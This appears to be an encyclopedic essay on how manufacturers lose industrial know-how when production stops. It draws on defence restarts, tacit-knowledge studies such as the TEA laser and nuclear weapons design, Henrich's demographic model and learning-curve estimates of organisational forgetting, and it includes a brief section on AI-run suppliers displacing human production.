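# Loss of industrial know-how and the difficulty of restarting abandoned production

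## What is lost when a production line closes

Industrial know-how is the practical ability to make a product consistently to the required quality, and a manufacturer can lose it after production stops. In 2023 Raytheon, the American company that builds the Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, was bringing back retired employees in their 70s to teach new workers how to assemble it, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*. The company still had the drawings, and there were finished missiles in American stockpiles.

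Makers of nuclear weapons materials, artillery shells, submarines and power reactors have had similar difficulties restarting production, though some restarts have gone quickly and cost far less than the original programme. These cases raise the questions of what is lost when production stops, how fast it is lost, and what it takes to get it back. A newer question is whether people could resume production later if AI systems come to run factories and people stop doing the work.

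### What a working line contains

In March 1992 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, held a workshop at which aircraft manufacturers listed what a company should keep if it might one day reopen a closed line. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993) includes the resulting list of 40 items, from drawings and master gauges to supplier lists and cost records, with 26 marked as required and the rest as optional. Nearly all the items that directly concern people (the names of key staff, job descriptions and videos, lessons learned, crew sizes) are optional.

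This seems inconsistent with the Stinger case. A likely reason is that the American aircraft industry in 1992 still employed many people whom a reopened line could hire, and Birkler warned that past experience covered only situations of that kind. Where such workers are not available, an inventory has to give as much weight to workers, and to the orders that keep them employed, as to tools.

Some of those workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it in doing a task but have not written it down, and often cannot. It is lost when they retire, change trades or die. A company can pay them to teach while they are still available, but after that money cannot directly restore the skill, and new workers have to rediscover it by trial. The American ammunition plants that Birkler's team questioned had already faced an extreme case, in which they could find nobody who had ever run the line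 for a 16-inch projectile last produced in the 1950s.

Written records survive better, but they can still be lost or inaccurate. They include drawings, process specifications, test procedures and inspection records, the last of which amount to building instructions. Documents disappear within a few years as staff leave, departments reorganise and plants move. Other records were wrong from the start. If a munitions plant had changed its process under a waiver instead of through a formal engineering change, the technical data might never have been updated. Birkler describes a large aerospace firm that assigned 25 people to follow the last unit down the line and note every difference between the plans and the actual work. Another 50 to 75 people worked on preservation and restart planning, over about 18 months.

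Storing a second copy of the records elsewhere costs very little. Replacing lost records is more expensive, and some of the information may not be recoverable. Engineers can measure a surviving part and redraw it, but they can't always tell from its shape the order of operations or the temperature used to make it.

Tooling and test equipment are easier to preserve or replace with money. When a line closes, the company can scrap its jigs, gauges and test sets, move them to other work or store them. It has little reason to store them, because bulky tools take up floor space that it cannot charge to any contract. Rockwell nevertheless spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tooling from the B-1A bomber, and estimated that this saved around $1 billion when the aircraft returned to production as the B-1B. The estimate is Rockwell's own, but it gives an idea of what replacing tooling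 can cost.

Replacing machinery also takes time, and a larger budget may not shorten the wait. *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that advanced machine tools can take years to arrive after the order. Stored machines tend to break down after long idleness, even with preventive maintenance. Safety rules also change, so a munitions line that now needs a wider safety distance around it may have to move to a new site.

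A closed line can also lose its supply of qualified materials and parts, meaning those tested and approved for that particular use. Part obsolescence occurs when a manufacturer can no longer buy a component because its maker has stopped producing it or closed. The official American definition, in the Defense Standardization Program's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)*, is somewhat broader, covering raw materials, software and impending losses. Microelectronics are often the cause. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, explains that commercial components have much shorter lives than the weapons that contain them.

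A manufacturer that expects a part to be discontinued can buy a lifetime's supply, but otherwise it must design and qualify a substitute. It can pay for the substitute and the tests, but it can rarely pay to have the original part made again. The tests may also extend well beyond the part itself. At the ammunition plants, restarting production after undocumented changes meant requalifying the entire process, including the workers and test equipment.

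Officials and managers often know little about sub-tier suppliers, the firms that supply the final manufacturer's suppliers. Loidolt cites a study from the 2010s of 35 important American munitions, in which 98 percent of the critical second- and third-tier components came from a single or sole source. If one of these firms closes or switches to more profitable work, every production line that depends on it stops.

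Some vendors finish their share of the last order several years before the final product leaves the factory, so part of the supply chain may already have gone before assembly ends. But a product that remains in service needs spare parts, and Birkler points out that this keeps many of the original suppliers in business. Where suppliers have gone, money can attract a replacement firm, but that firm has to want the work and pass qualification.

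A trained workforce includes new entrants who are learning from the others, and that supply stops as soon as the plant stops hiring, which may be well before closure. Higher wages will fill vacancies but will do little to shorten the time it takes to learn a trade. CSIS notes that an apprentice welder can take years to master the skill, and that a crew of newcomers must also learn to work together. Loidolt (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* that skilled labour is perhaps the input with the longest lead time in munitions production. At the ammunition plants, the learning period grew in direct proportion to the number of new people, some of whom also needed security clearances before they could start.

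Steady orders pay for all of this, and a closure ends them. At least this loss can be directly replaced with money, but one large order is not the same as a steady flow. The US Department of Defense is generally the only American buyer of defence goods, and contractors have been unwilling to risk capital on extra capacity without signed contracts. Loidolt writes that when purchases swing between boom and bust, companies risk being unable to keep their workers or maintain their equipment. An emergency order may fill a factory for two years, but a small supplier may still not buy a machine that takes much longer to pay for itself.

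### Forgetting, and cold and warm lines

Economists use the term "organisational forgetting" for the loss over time of productive ability that a firm or plant gained by producing. The first unit made after a break takes more labour hours than the last unit made before the break. The plant has slipped back along its learning curve, which is the fall in labour or cost per unit as total output grows.

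Forgetting in this sense covers only part of the inventory above. Three of the older cost models that Birkler reviewed require the estimator to judge how much survives of five things: production labour, supervisory labour, planning, methods and tooling. They leave out suppliers and parts. A plant could therefore retain all five and still be unable to build its product because one chip was no longer sold. The two kinds of loss also need different remedies, since retraining the workforce does not replace a missing chip.

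How much a plant can lose depends heavily on whether its line is cold or warm. A cold line has stopped and lost its staff or suppliers, while a warm line still produces, if only a little, which keeps some people in practice and some suppliers in business. Loidolt uses "warm" in roughly this way when he recommends continuous funding for selected munitions.

The older literature's use of "warm" can mislead. Birkler's "warm" line is one that the owner leaves complete in its original factory, with every tool in place but no production and only a caretaker staff. This is really a cold line with very well-kept equipment. Keeping a line this way preserves the tooling but does almost nothing to retain the workforce, so Birkler counts training new production staff among its costs. A true warm line is what Birkler calls low-rate production.

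### Restarts, increases and new products

Published accounts often describe three different situations as lost know-how: restarting production of an item whose line has shut down, increasing output from a line that is already running, and trying to make something that nobody has made before.

Expanding a running line presents different obstacles from restarting a closed one. On a running line, the people who know the work are still there and can train others. CSIS describes the usual steps as finding out whether the factory has spare capacity, adding workers or shifts (up to three a day), looking for faster methods, and getting every supplier to deliver more. If that fails, the company may need another building and have to wait for permits, construction and machine tools. All of this can take years even at a plant that has lost no know-how. A factory's failure to double its output is therefore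 poor evidence of lost knowledge, unless someone shows that the limit was a lack of skill rather than a shortage of machines or rocket motors.

American defence writers call a temporary increase in production a "surge". Loidolt defines it as a time-bound rise in the rate of production or delivery, without full mobilisation of the civilian economy, and applies the word to both idle and active lines. This suits his comparison of how quickly production of different munitions recovered, but a failed surge in his sense may be a failed restart or only a slow increase.

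A company making a new product has no earlier ability to lose. It has to design the item, build prototypes and test them before it can settle into production, and Birkler estimated in 1993 that an all-new American weapon programme could take up to ten years. Some famous examples of lost technology are closer to this case than they seem, including the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Space Review argues that NASA would neither want nor need the original blueprints to rebuild it, because the agency would use welding methods, alloys and computer-controlled machines that did not exist in the 1960s. The result would be a new product that looked like the old one, and its cost would be a poor measure of how much know-how had been lost.

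Many real cases fall between the categories. The B-1 bomber never reached true production in its first phase, so its "restart" included much unfinished development. The C-5 transport returned as a revised model, with a new wing and some new cockpit electronics. Warships fit the categories least well because yards usually build them one at a time, sometimes with other types in between, and two yards may share a design. For a ship, it is probably more useful to ask how long ago the yard last built anything of comparable difficulty than to look for the date a line closed.

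### AI-run suppliers

At an AI-run supplier, AI systems would do the design, planning and operation, and few or no people would be able to do the work. If such suppliers took the orders in some industry because they were cheaper or better, the firms that relied on human workers would close their lines. The losses described above would then begin, as workers retired, tools went for scrap and small suppliers found other customers. Nobody would have an urgent reason to notice, because the product would still be available. The losses would cause trouble only if people later needed to make the product themselves.

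Past closures are a fair guide to how a human workforce disperses, since this happens in much the same way whoever took its orders, but they are a weaker guide to recovery. Birkler had no data on restarts where the original developer and producer had gone, and cautioned that restarting might be less practical once a whole industry had declined and a generation of skilled workers had scattered. Displacement across an industry could bring both conditions at once, and might leave no neighbouring aircraft plant to hire from and, after long enough, no retirees to call.

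The product may also have changed since people last made it. If AI systems had redesigned it and developed new ways of making it, people would never have been able to make that version. They would have to learn to make it as a new product, or go back to an older version that no longer fitted the parts and machines on sale.

Automation could make production easier to restart in some ways. An automated factory might record its settings, faults and corrections far more fully than any human shop ever did, and an AI system that was still working and available might teach people the job. The older restarts don't test either possibility, because people had held the knowledge that those companies had to recover.

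## Field studies of knowledge that is not written down

Better records would make any restart easier, but only to the extent that people can write a skill down. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that they can write down only part of it. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, and a physicist can write out the rule relating the curve of the bicycle's path to its lean and speed. Hardly any cyclist knows the rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi named such knowledge tacit.

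He also described an imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had watched in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce one good bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. The Hungarian factory seems to have lacked something that neither the machine nor its instructions supplied, but the example doesn't show what it was. Sociologists later looked for cases they could examine more closely.

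### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000 for equipment, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make one.

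In the summer of 1971 the British sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and the literature, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

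Success was easy to judge, because the laser either worked or did not. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers of information Collins traced involved someone moving for an extended period. A single visit was often not enough, and builders went back or telephoned again after a failed attempt. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

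So much contact was necessary partly because the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. He said he saw this only because of his previous experience. Collins later described a similar problem in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, while someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. The longer lead would have too much inductance for the laser to work.

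The problem with the lead is easy to write down once somebody has understood it. Some of what the laboratories lacked was therefore unwritten only because nobody had noticed that it mattered, unlike a cyclist's balance, which written instructions cannot teach. A manufacturer can recover much of this unnoticed knowledge by watching people work before a line closes, as the aerospace firm did when it sent 25 people to follow its last unit down the line.

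Personal contact could also pass on mistakes. One successful laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found the shape impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

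Secrecy explains some of the failures. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and scientists who feared larger rivals answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. A closed factory's records may be more complete, since the company wrote them for its own workers. Collins also warned that the laser was unusually well suited to his argument, because the field was new and physicists had not learned the necessary skills in their training.

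### Weapons designers and the loss of practice

The laser builders were spreading a skill that people still practised. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) considered what would happen if practice stopped. They studied nuclear weapons, which most experts believed nobody could forget how to make because so much of the relevant science is public.

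Their argument starts from the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can store and copy explicit knowledge, so if it is widely held it should survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge passes from one practitioner to another, and a skill decays if nobody practises it. After a long enough break (they suggest two generations), nobody would be left to teach it. Later builders would still have diagrams and surviving examples, but they would have to work out part of the skill again, which might be no easier than the first time. They might not know whether they had recovered the same skill. Modern archaeologists, for instance, have taught themselves to chip flint, but they can't be sure that they do it as Palaeolithic people did.

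The first evidence for this is historical. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes the study, describes how badly the founders of Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, underestimated their task. Much of the necessary physics was known by 1943, and one leading physicist thought the rest would be easy. An early plan called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

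MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers said they relied on judgement as well as theory and computer programs. A newcomer with a background in relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers learned mostly by working alongside senior designers, who also reviewed the results. In the late 1980s the United States had roughly fifty good designers by one interviewee's count and seventy by another's. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not.

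Manufacturing also relied on judgement. Production plants regularly asked the laboratories whether a slightly nicked or scratched part was still acceptable, and in the late 1980s one laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Another source quoted in the study wrote that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, and that plant workers learned to fill in what was missing.

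Some of these people had reasons to stress how hard their work was to replace. They belonged to an elite whose jobs were under threat, and part of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, so they also looked at how other countries had acquired the same ability.

The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy an American atomic bomb design. The Soviet team had documents from a spy but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, whereas Britain had sent more than twenty people there, some of whom wrote down what they remembered. The Soviet copy took four years and the British one five, both longer than the original had taken. In 1944, British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

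These times are a poor measure of missing skill because the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry, while the British programme had fewer resources and had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. The comparison also makes it harder to generalise from the laser study, since the team with personal experience took longer than the team with papers.

The early record of Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, is weak evidence that documents are insufficient for copying. Livermore opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first three tests were failures or disappointments, but it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Other countries' experience is evidence that documents can be enough, since their first tests all seem to have succeeded and most of the well-documented programmes had little personal contact with an earlier one.

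Later builders know that the task is possible and have some idea of how hard it is. They can borrow skills from civil nuclear power and from other military work, and they may find a simpler way to a cruder result. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore use "uninvention" to mean only that any renewed effort would have some of the characteristics of reinvention, not that it would fail.

An institution can also act to preserve its skills before they disappear. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist's account of the American nuclear weapons laboratories after testing ended, describes designers using simulations to train successors who would maintain weapons they could not test. The laboratories were also trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. They could do this because the government still paid them to look after existing weapons. A company that has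 closed a production line seldom has a customer who will pay for such training. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skills as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

### A model of skill in a shrinking group

Skill might also decline while people are still practising it, if there are too few of them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of this to explain the small toolkit of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that the Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

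The Tasmanians had never developed some of the missing tools, but they had apparently lost others. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer, so the model had to explain why a group might lose some skills while improving others.

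In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next round of learners copies the best of those. Henrich represents the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for extreme values. The average change in skill from one round to the next is then:

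$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

The symbol $z$ stands for a person's skill, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ for the change in the group's average. The most likely result for a learner falls short of the model's skill by $\alpha$, which is larger for harder skills, while $\beta$ measures how widely the results vary. $N$ is the number of people who can learn from one another, $\ln N$ is its natural logarithm, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577. Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives the critical population size:

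$$N^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta-\varepsilon}$$

Below this number the skill declines, because the group produces too few exceptional learners to make up for the usual losses in copying. The critical size rises steeply with difficulty, because adding one to $\alpha/\beta$ multiplies it by about 2.7. With $\beta$ set at 1, the formula gives a critical size of about 616 for a skill with an $\alpha$ of 7 and about 4,550 for one with an $\alpha$ of 9. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates the model, reports similar figures of 639 and 4,806. If the number of learners fell from 5,000 to 1,000, the easier skill would keep improving but the harder one would start to decline.

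Henrich saw roughly this pattern in Tasmania. He estimated the island's pool of learners at 800 to 1,000, starting from a population of 4,000 and allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women.

Nobody can yet apply the formula to a factory. It implies that a pool of fifty weapons designers could maintain only skills with an $\alpha/\beta$ below about 4.5, but nobody has shown what $\alpha/\beta$ is for weapons design or any other industrial skill. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for different tools. $N$ is also hard to determine. *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, a later paper using a computer model, shows that the effective number can differ from both the total population and the number of people teaching.

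The equation also leaves out written instructions and any period when work stops, so it is closer to a shrinking trade, or a warm line with a handful of workers, than to a cold line. Formal teaching could help a small group by reducing learners' errors, as the textbook chapter suggests.

### The dispute over population size

The anthropologist Dwight Read challenged Henrich's explanation in 2006. He argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their circumstances and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environmental risk than on population. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model.

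In his original paper, Henrich had already tested the idea that a cold maritime climate made complex tools unnecessary. The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals, yet they used nets, barbed spears, bows and bone tools. This is good evidence that climate alone is not the explanation. It supports the model less strongly. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice Tasmania's population, but the two places also differed in other ways.

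Krist Vaesen and several co-authors argued in 2016 that Henrich's model and a later one based on it connect population to culture only under implausible conditions. One difficulty is the assumption that learners copy the best practitioner, because children in many small societies may learn crafts mainly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for this. If a fraction $p$ of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the whole right-hand side of the first equation is multiplied by $p$. Change becomes slower, but the critical population stays the same as long as children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent. If they do lose something, the group has to be larger to keep the skill.

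The critics also questioned the evidence. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, opposed using population size to explain changes in early technology, partly because studies of recent hunter-gatherers had often failed to find the expected link. Henrich and other supporters replied that counting only the members of one group can leave out neighbours they also learn from, and that laboratory experiments had found an effect of group size.

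This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with historical data, because researchers rarely know who learned from whom. The model shows how a small group could lose a difficult skill, but it is uncertain whether this happened in Tasmania. The Tasmanian losses also took thousands of years, so they are no guide to a trade whose workers retire within a decade or two.

### Copying from paper and rediscovery

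Collins left open the possibility of building a laser from published sources alone. Someone might even reinvent the device without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. He also came across an unusually thorough article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was using it to build a laser, but began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. The call evidently helped, but the group might have succeeded without it.

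Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a measurement of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy. Russian physicists made the measurement first. Researchers outside Russia repeated it about 20 years later, having spent some of those years trying. Missing tacit knowledge accounts for at least part of the delay. Collins thought that adding a little information to experimental reports could make such work easier to repeat.

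Copying a technology from written descriptions was slow and unreliable in these cases, but the delays had too many other causes to show how long rediscovery takes. The laser builders and the foreign weapons programmes were also learning to make something for the first time, whereas American plants later tried to recover their organisation's lost ability to make a material code-named FOGBANK. To estimate how fast such an ability fades, researchers need production records that show the labour used on each unit before and after a break.

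## Statistical estimates of how fast producers forget

Economists have estimated organisational forgetting from plant records of the labour hours spent on each ship or aircraft. They fit a learning curve to the records, then check whether a curve in which old experience fades fits better. Their estimates of the loss range from zero to a quarter of a plant's experience each month.

### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

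In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright published evidence that the cost of an airframe falls as its manufacturer builds more of them. He was careful not to call this a learning curve, as Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out. The name came to be attached to it anyway, though costs can fall with output for other reasons, such as new machinery. The usual formula is:

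$$L = A E^{\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the hours of labour needed for a unit, and $A$ is the hours the first unit took. $E$ is the plant's experience, which starts at 1 for the first unit and rises by one with each unit built. The exponent $\beta$ is a negative number that sets how steeply labour falls. Each time $E$ doubles, $L$ is multiplied by $2^{\beta}$. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling reduces $L$ to 80 percent of its previous value, so $\beta$ is about −0.32. If the first unit took 100,000 hours, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

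Some cost estimators apply the same formula to the average cost of all units so far. In an example from *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a guide by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the first ten units cost an average of $100 each. With a 90 percent slope, the average falls to $90 for the first 20 units and $81 for the first 40. An 80 percent curve for averages is therefore not quite the same as an 80 percent curve for individual units, the kind used here.

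In the ordinary formula, a unit built ten years ago counts for as much as one built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in 1990 by letting experience fade:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

$E_t$ is the plant's experience in month $t$, and $q_{t-1}$ is the number of units it finished the month before. The retention rate $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If $\delta$ is 1, the plant forgets nothing and the formula reduces to a count of past output. If $\delta$ is 0.95, the plant loses 5 percent of its experience each month. Researchers can't observe $\delta$ directly, so they estimate it together with $\beta$ by finding the pair of values whose predicted hours best match the recorded hours.

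If a plant makes $q$ units a month and retains a fraction $\delta$ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience levels off at $q/(1-\delta)$. Each month's new units then only replace the experience lost, so labour per unit stops falling. This level equals 20 months' output if the plant loses 5 percent of its experience a month, and five months' output if it loses 20 percent.

The same expression implies that if a plant keeps a line warm at a tenth of its old output, the line's experience will sink towards a tenth of the old level. On an 80 percent curve, each unit will then take about 2.1 times as much labour as before. A higher rate of forgetting only makes this happen sooner. The formula doesn't count the benefit of keeping some suppliers and skilled people in place, which the warm line would still do.

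Steady production also makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, notes that the same records might fit a 20 percent fall in labour per unit with each doubling of cumulative output and no forgetting, or a 25 percent fall with 5 percent forgetting. To tell these apart, researchers need a plant whose output rose and fell substantially.

### A twelve-month halt

Suppose a plant on an 80 percent curve stops for a year. With no new output, each month multiplies its experience by $\delta$, so after twelve months it has $\delta^{12}$ of what it had. The first-unit figure $A$ cancels out when we compare the next unit with the last one before the halt:

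$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = \left(\delta^{12}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 2} \approx -0.322$$

If the plant loses 5 percent of its experience a month, $\delta$ is 0.95:

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.540, \qquad 0.540^{-0.322} \approx 1.22$$

It keeps 54 percent of its experience, and the next unit takes about 22 percent more labour. If it loses 20 percent a month, $\delta$ is 0.80:

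$$0.80^{12} \approx 0.0687, \qquad 0.0687^{-0.322} \approx 2.37$$

In the second case, the producer keeps about 7 percent of its experience, and the next unit takes about 137 percent more labour. A unit that needed 100,000 hours before the halt would need roughly 122,000 in the first case and 237,000 in the second.

The plant that forgets faster also regains its old productivity sooner. If both plants had been producing steadily before the halt and could find enough workers to return to their old output at once, the plant that forgets slowly would still need about 10 percent more labour per unit a year after restarting than it did before the halt. The other plant would need only about 2 percent more, because it never had more than about five months' output worth of experience to rebuild.

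### Estimates from ships and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested their formula on Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War, and found rapid forgetting. In a 2025 book quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the physicist César Hidalgo puts their estimate at about 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped production for a year would keep between 3 and 14 percent of its experience.

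Later work on the same ships weakened this result. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) added data on the yards' capital investment and the quality of their ships, drawn from wartime records in the National Archives. Including the capital data changed the estimates of learning, and some of the apparent gain in productivity came from building lower-quality ships. If new equipment accounts for part of the fall in labour, a model that omits it will give a wrong estimate of how much the yards learned, and perhaps also of how much they forgot.

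Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then re-estimated forgetting with production data he compiled from primary sources in the same archives. He could allow for changes in the mix of ships, try different forms of the learning curve and examine labour turnover. His estimates of the rate of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate may well be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds of a yard's experience after a year. In either case, the Liberty ships are no longer good evidence of a loss of 20 percent a month.

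The L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built in California, is a better test because its output varied widely. Lockheed delivered 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates from four to 42 a year, and gave Benkard its labour figures, which were complete for 238 aircraft. Up to the 112th aircraft, the figures resemble a typical learning curve, with labour per aircraft falling to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took. The hours then rose and stayed well above that low point, although Lockheed's cumulative output was still growing.

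An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but not the whole series. When Benkard allowed for forgetting in his model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. His first estimate of $\delta$, the share of experience retained each month, was 0.952. It rose to 0.960 when he accounted for differences between versions of the aircraft. At that rate, 4 percent of existing experience is lost each month and 61 percent remains after a year.

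This is a slower rate of forgetting than in the first half of the worked example, but Lockheed's learning curve was much steeper, with $\beta$ at −0.63. On Benkard's figures, a twelve-month halt would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 36 percent. On an 80 percent curve, the same loss of experience would add only 17 percent. A monthly rate of forgetting is therefore of little use for estimating the extra labour after a halt without the slope of the learning curve.

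The change in Benkard's estimate also shows how a change in product mix can look like forgetting. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of experience carried over between this version and the others, so the first one took about 25 percent more labour than a standard aircraft. Lockheed introduced it just as hours were rising for other reasons, so treating all the aircraft as identical slightly overstated how fast the company forgot.

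Benkard considered explanations other than forgetting for the rise in hours per aircraft. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A strike in the last three months of 1977 came near the start of the rise, but hours peaked for the second time with an aircraft finished in March 1980. Adding the strike to the model made almost no difference.

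His preferred explanation was turnover, made worse by a union agreement on seniority. Long-serving workers could claim better jobs when they opened up, and could displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. When Lockheed expanded, it was retraining existing workers as well as training new ones. A manufacturer with a different agreement might have forgotten more slowly.

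### Strikes and missing parts

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that the three first compared the production costs of the MD-80 and the L-1011 before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike, then soon returned to their usual level.

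They attribute the quick recovery partly to supervisors and managers taking the strikers' places on the line, so the plant kept people who knew the work and only the strikers got out of practice. An earlier study of an aircraft plant, Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski's *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?* (2002), had similar results. In its simulations, production returned to its earlier level within one to four months of events such as strikes and slowdowns.

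These recoveries are strong evidence against a loss of 20 percent a month, which on an 80 percent curve would add about 24 percent to labour after a complete three-month halt. They are weaker evidence against Benkard's figures, which imply an increase of only about 8 percent after three months, and the increase should be smaller in a plant that kept its managers at work. Slow forgetting would produce roughly the small rise in costs seen after a strike, but so would rustiness among the strikers, even if the organisation had forgotten nothing.

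Kleiner and his co-authors have a stronger argument about parts. According to Clement, their production model included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched actual MD-80 costs without assuming any forgetting, including during a costly period when output was rising to meet new orders. For the L-1011, they had no figures on parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Forgetting again seemed less important, though they did not conclude that it was absent.

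*The Cost of Upstream Strikes* examines an aircraft factory whose own workers were not on strike when workers elsewhere in its supply chain walked out. The factory began large layoffs 26 days later. Its assembly costs rose by 47 percent during the strike and stayed high for months. They may have stayed high because of lingering parts shortages, the effects of the layoffs, or the bad feeling the strike left between the unions.

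The L-1011 dispute is hard to settle because a manufacturer with new orders may be hiring and retraining people in the same months that its suppliers fall behind. Benkard had very little data on materials. He tested whether aluminium and oil prices changed his results, and they hardly did, but those prices may not reflect the late arrival of a particular part. Kleiner and his co-authors had to approximate the shortages at Lockheed. The difference matters a good deal to someone planning a restart, because the arrival of late parts ends a shortage but does not restore lost skills, which workers have to learn again.

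### Workers who leave and workers who get rusty

If a plant loses know-how, researchers cannot tell from its total output and hours worked whether experienced workers left or those who stayed lost practice. With only these totals, they also have to treat the experience of a worker who left years ago as if it were still as useful as a current worker's.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes of forgetting using records of ambulance crews in Mississippi. They calculated each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 trauma calls between 1991 and 2005. For calls from 2001 onwards, they measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. They adjusted for the injuries, the location, the time of day and many other factors. Ambulance services send whichever crew is near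 and free, so experienced paramedics don't systematically get the easier cases.

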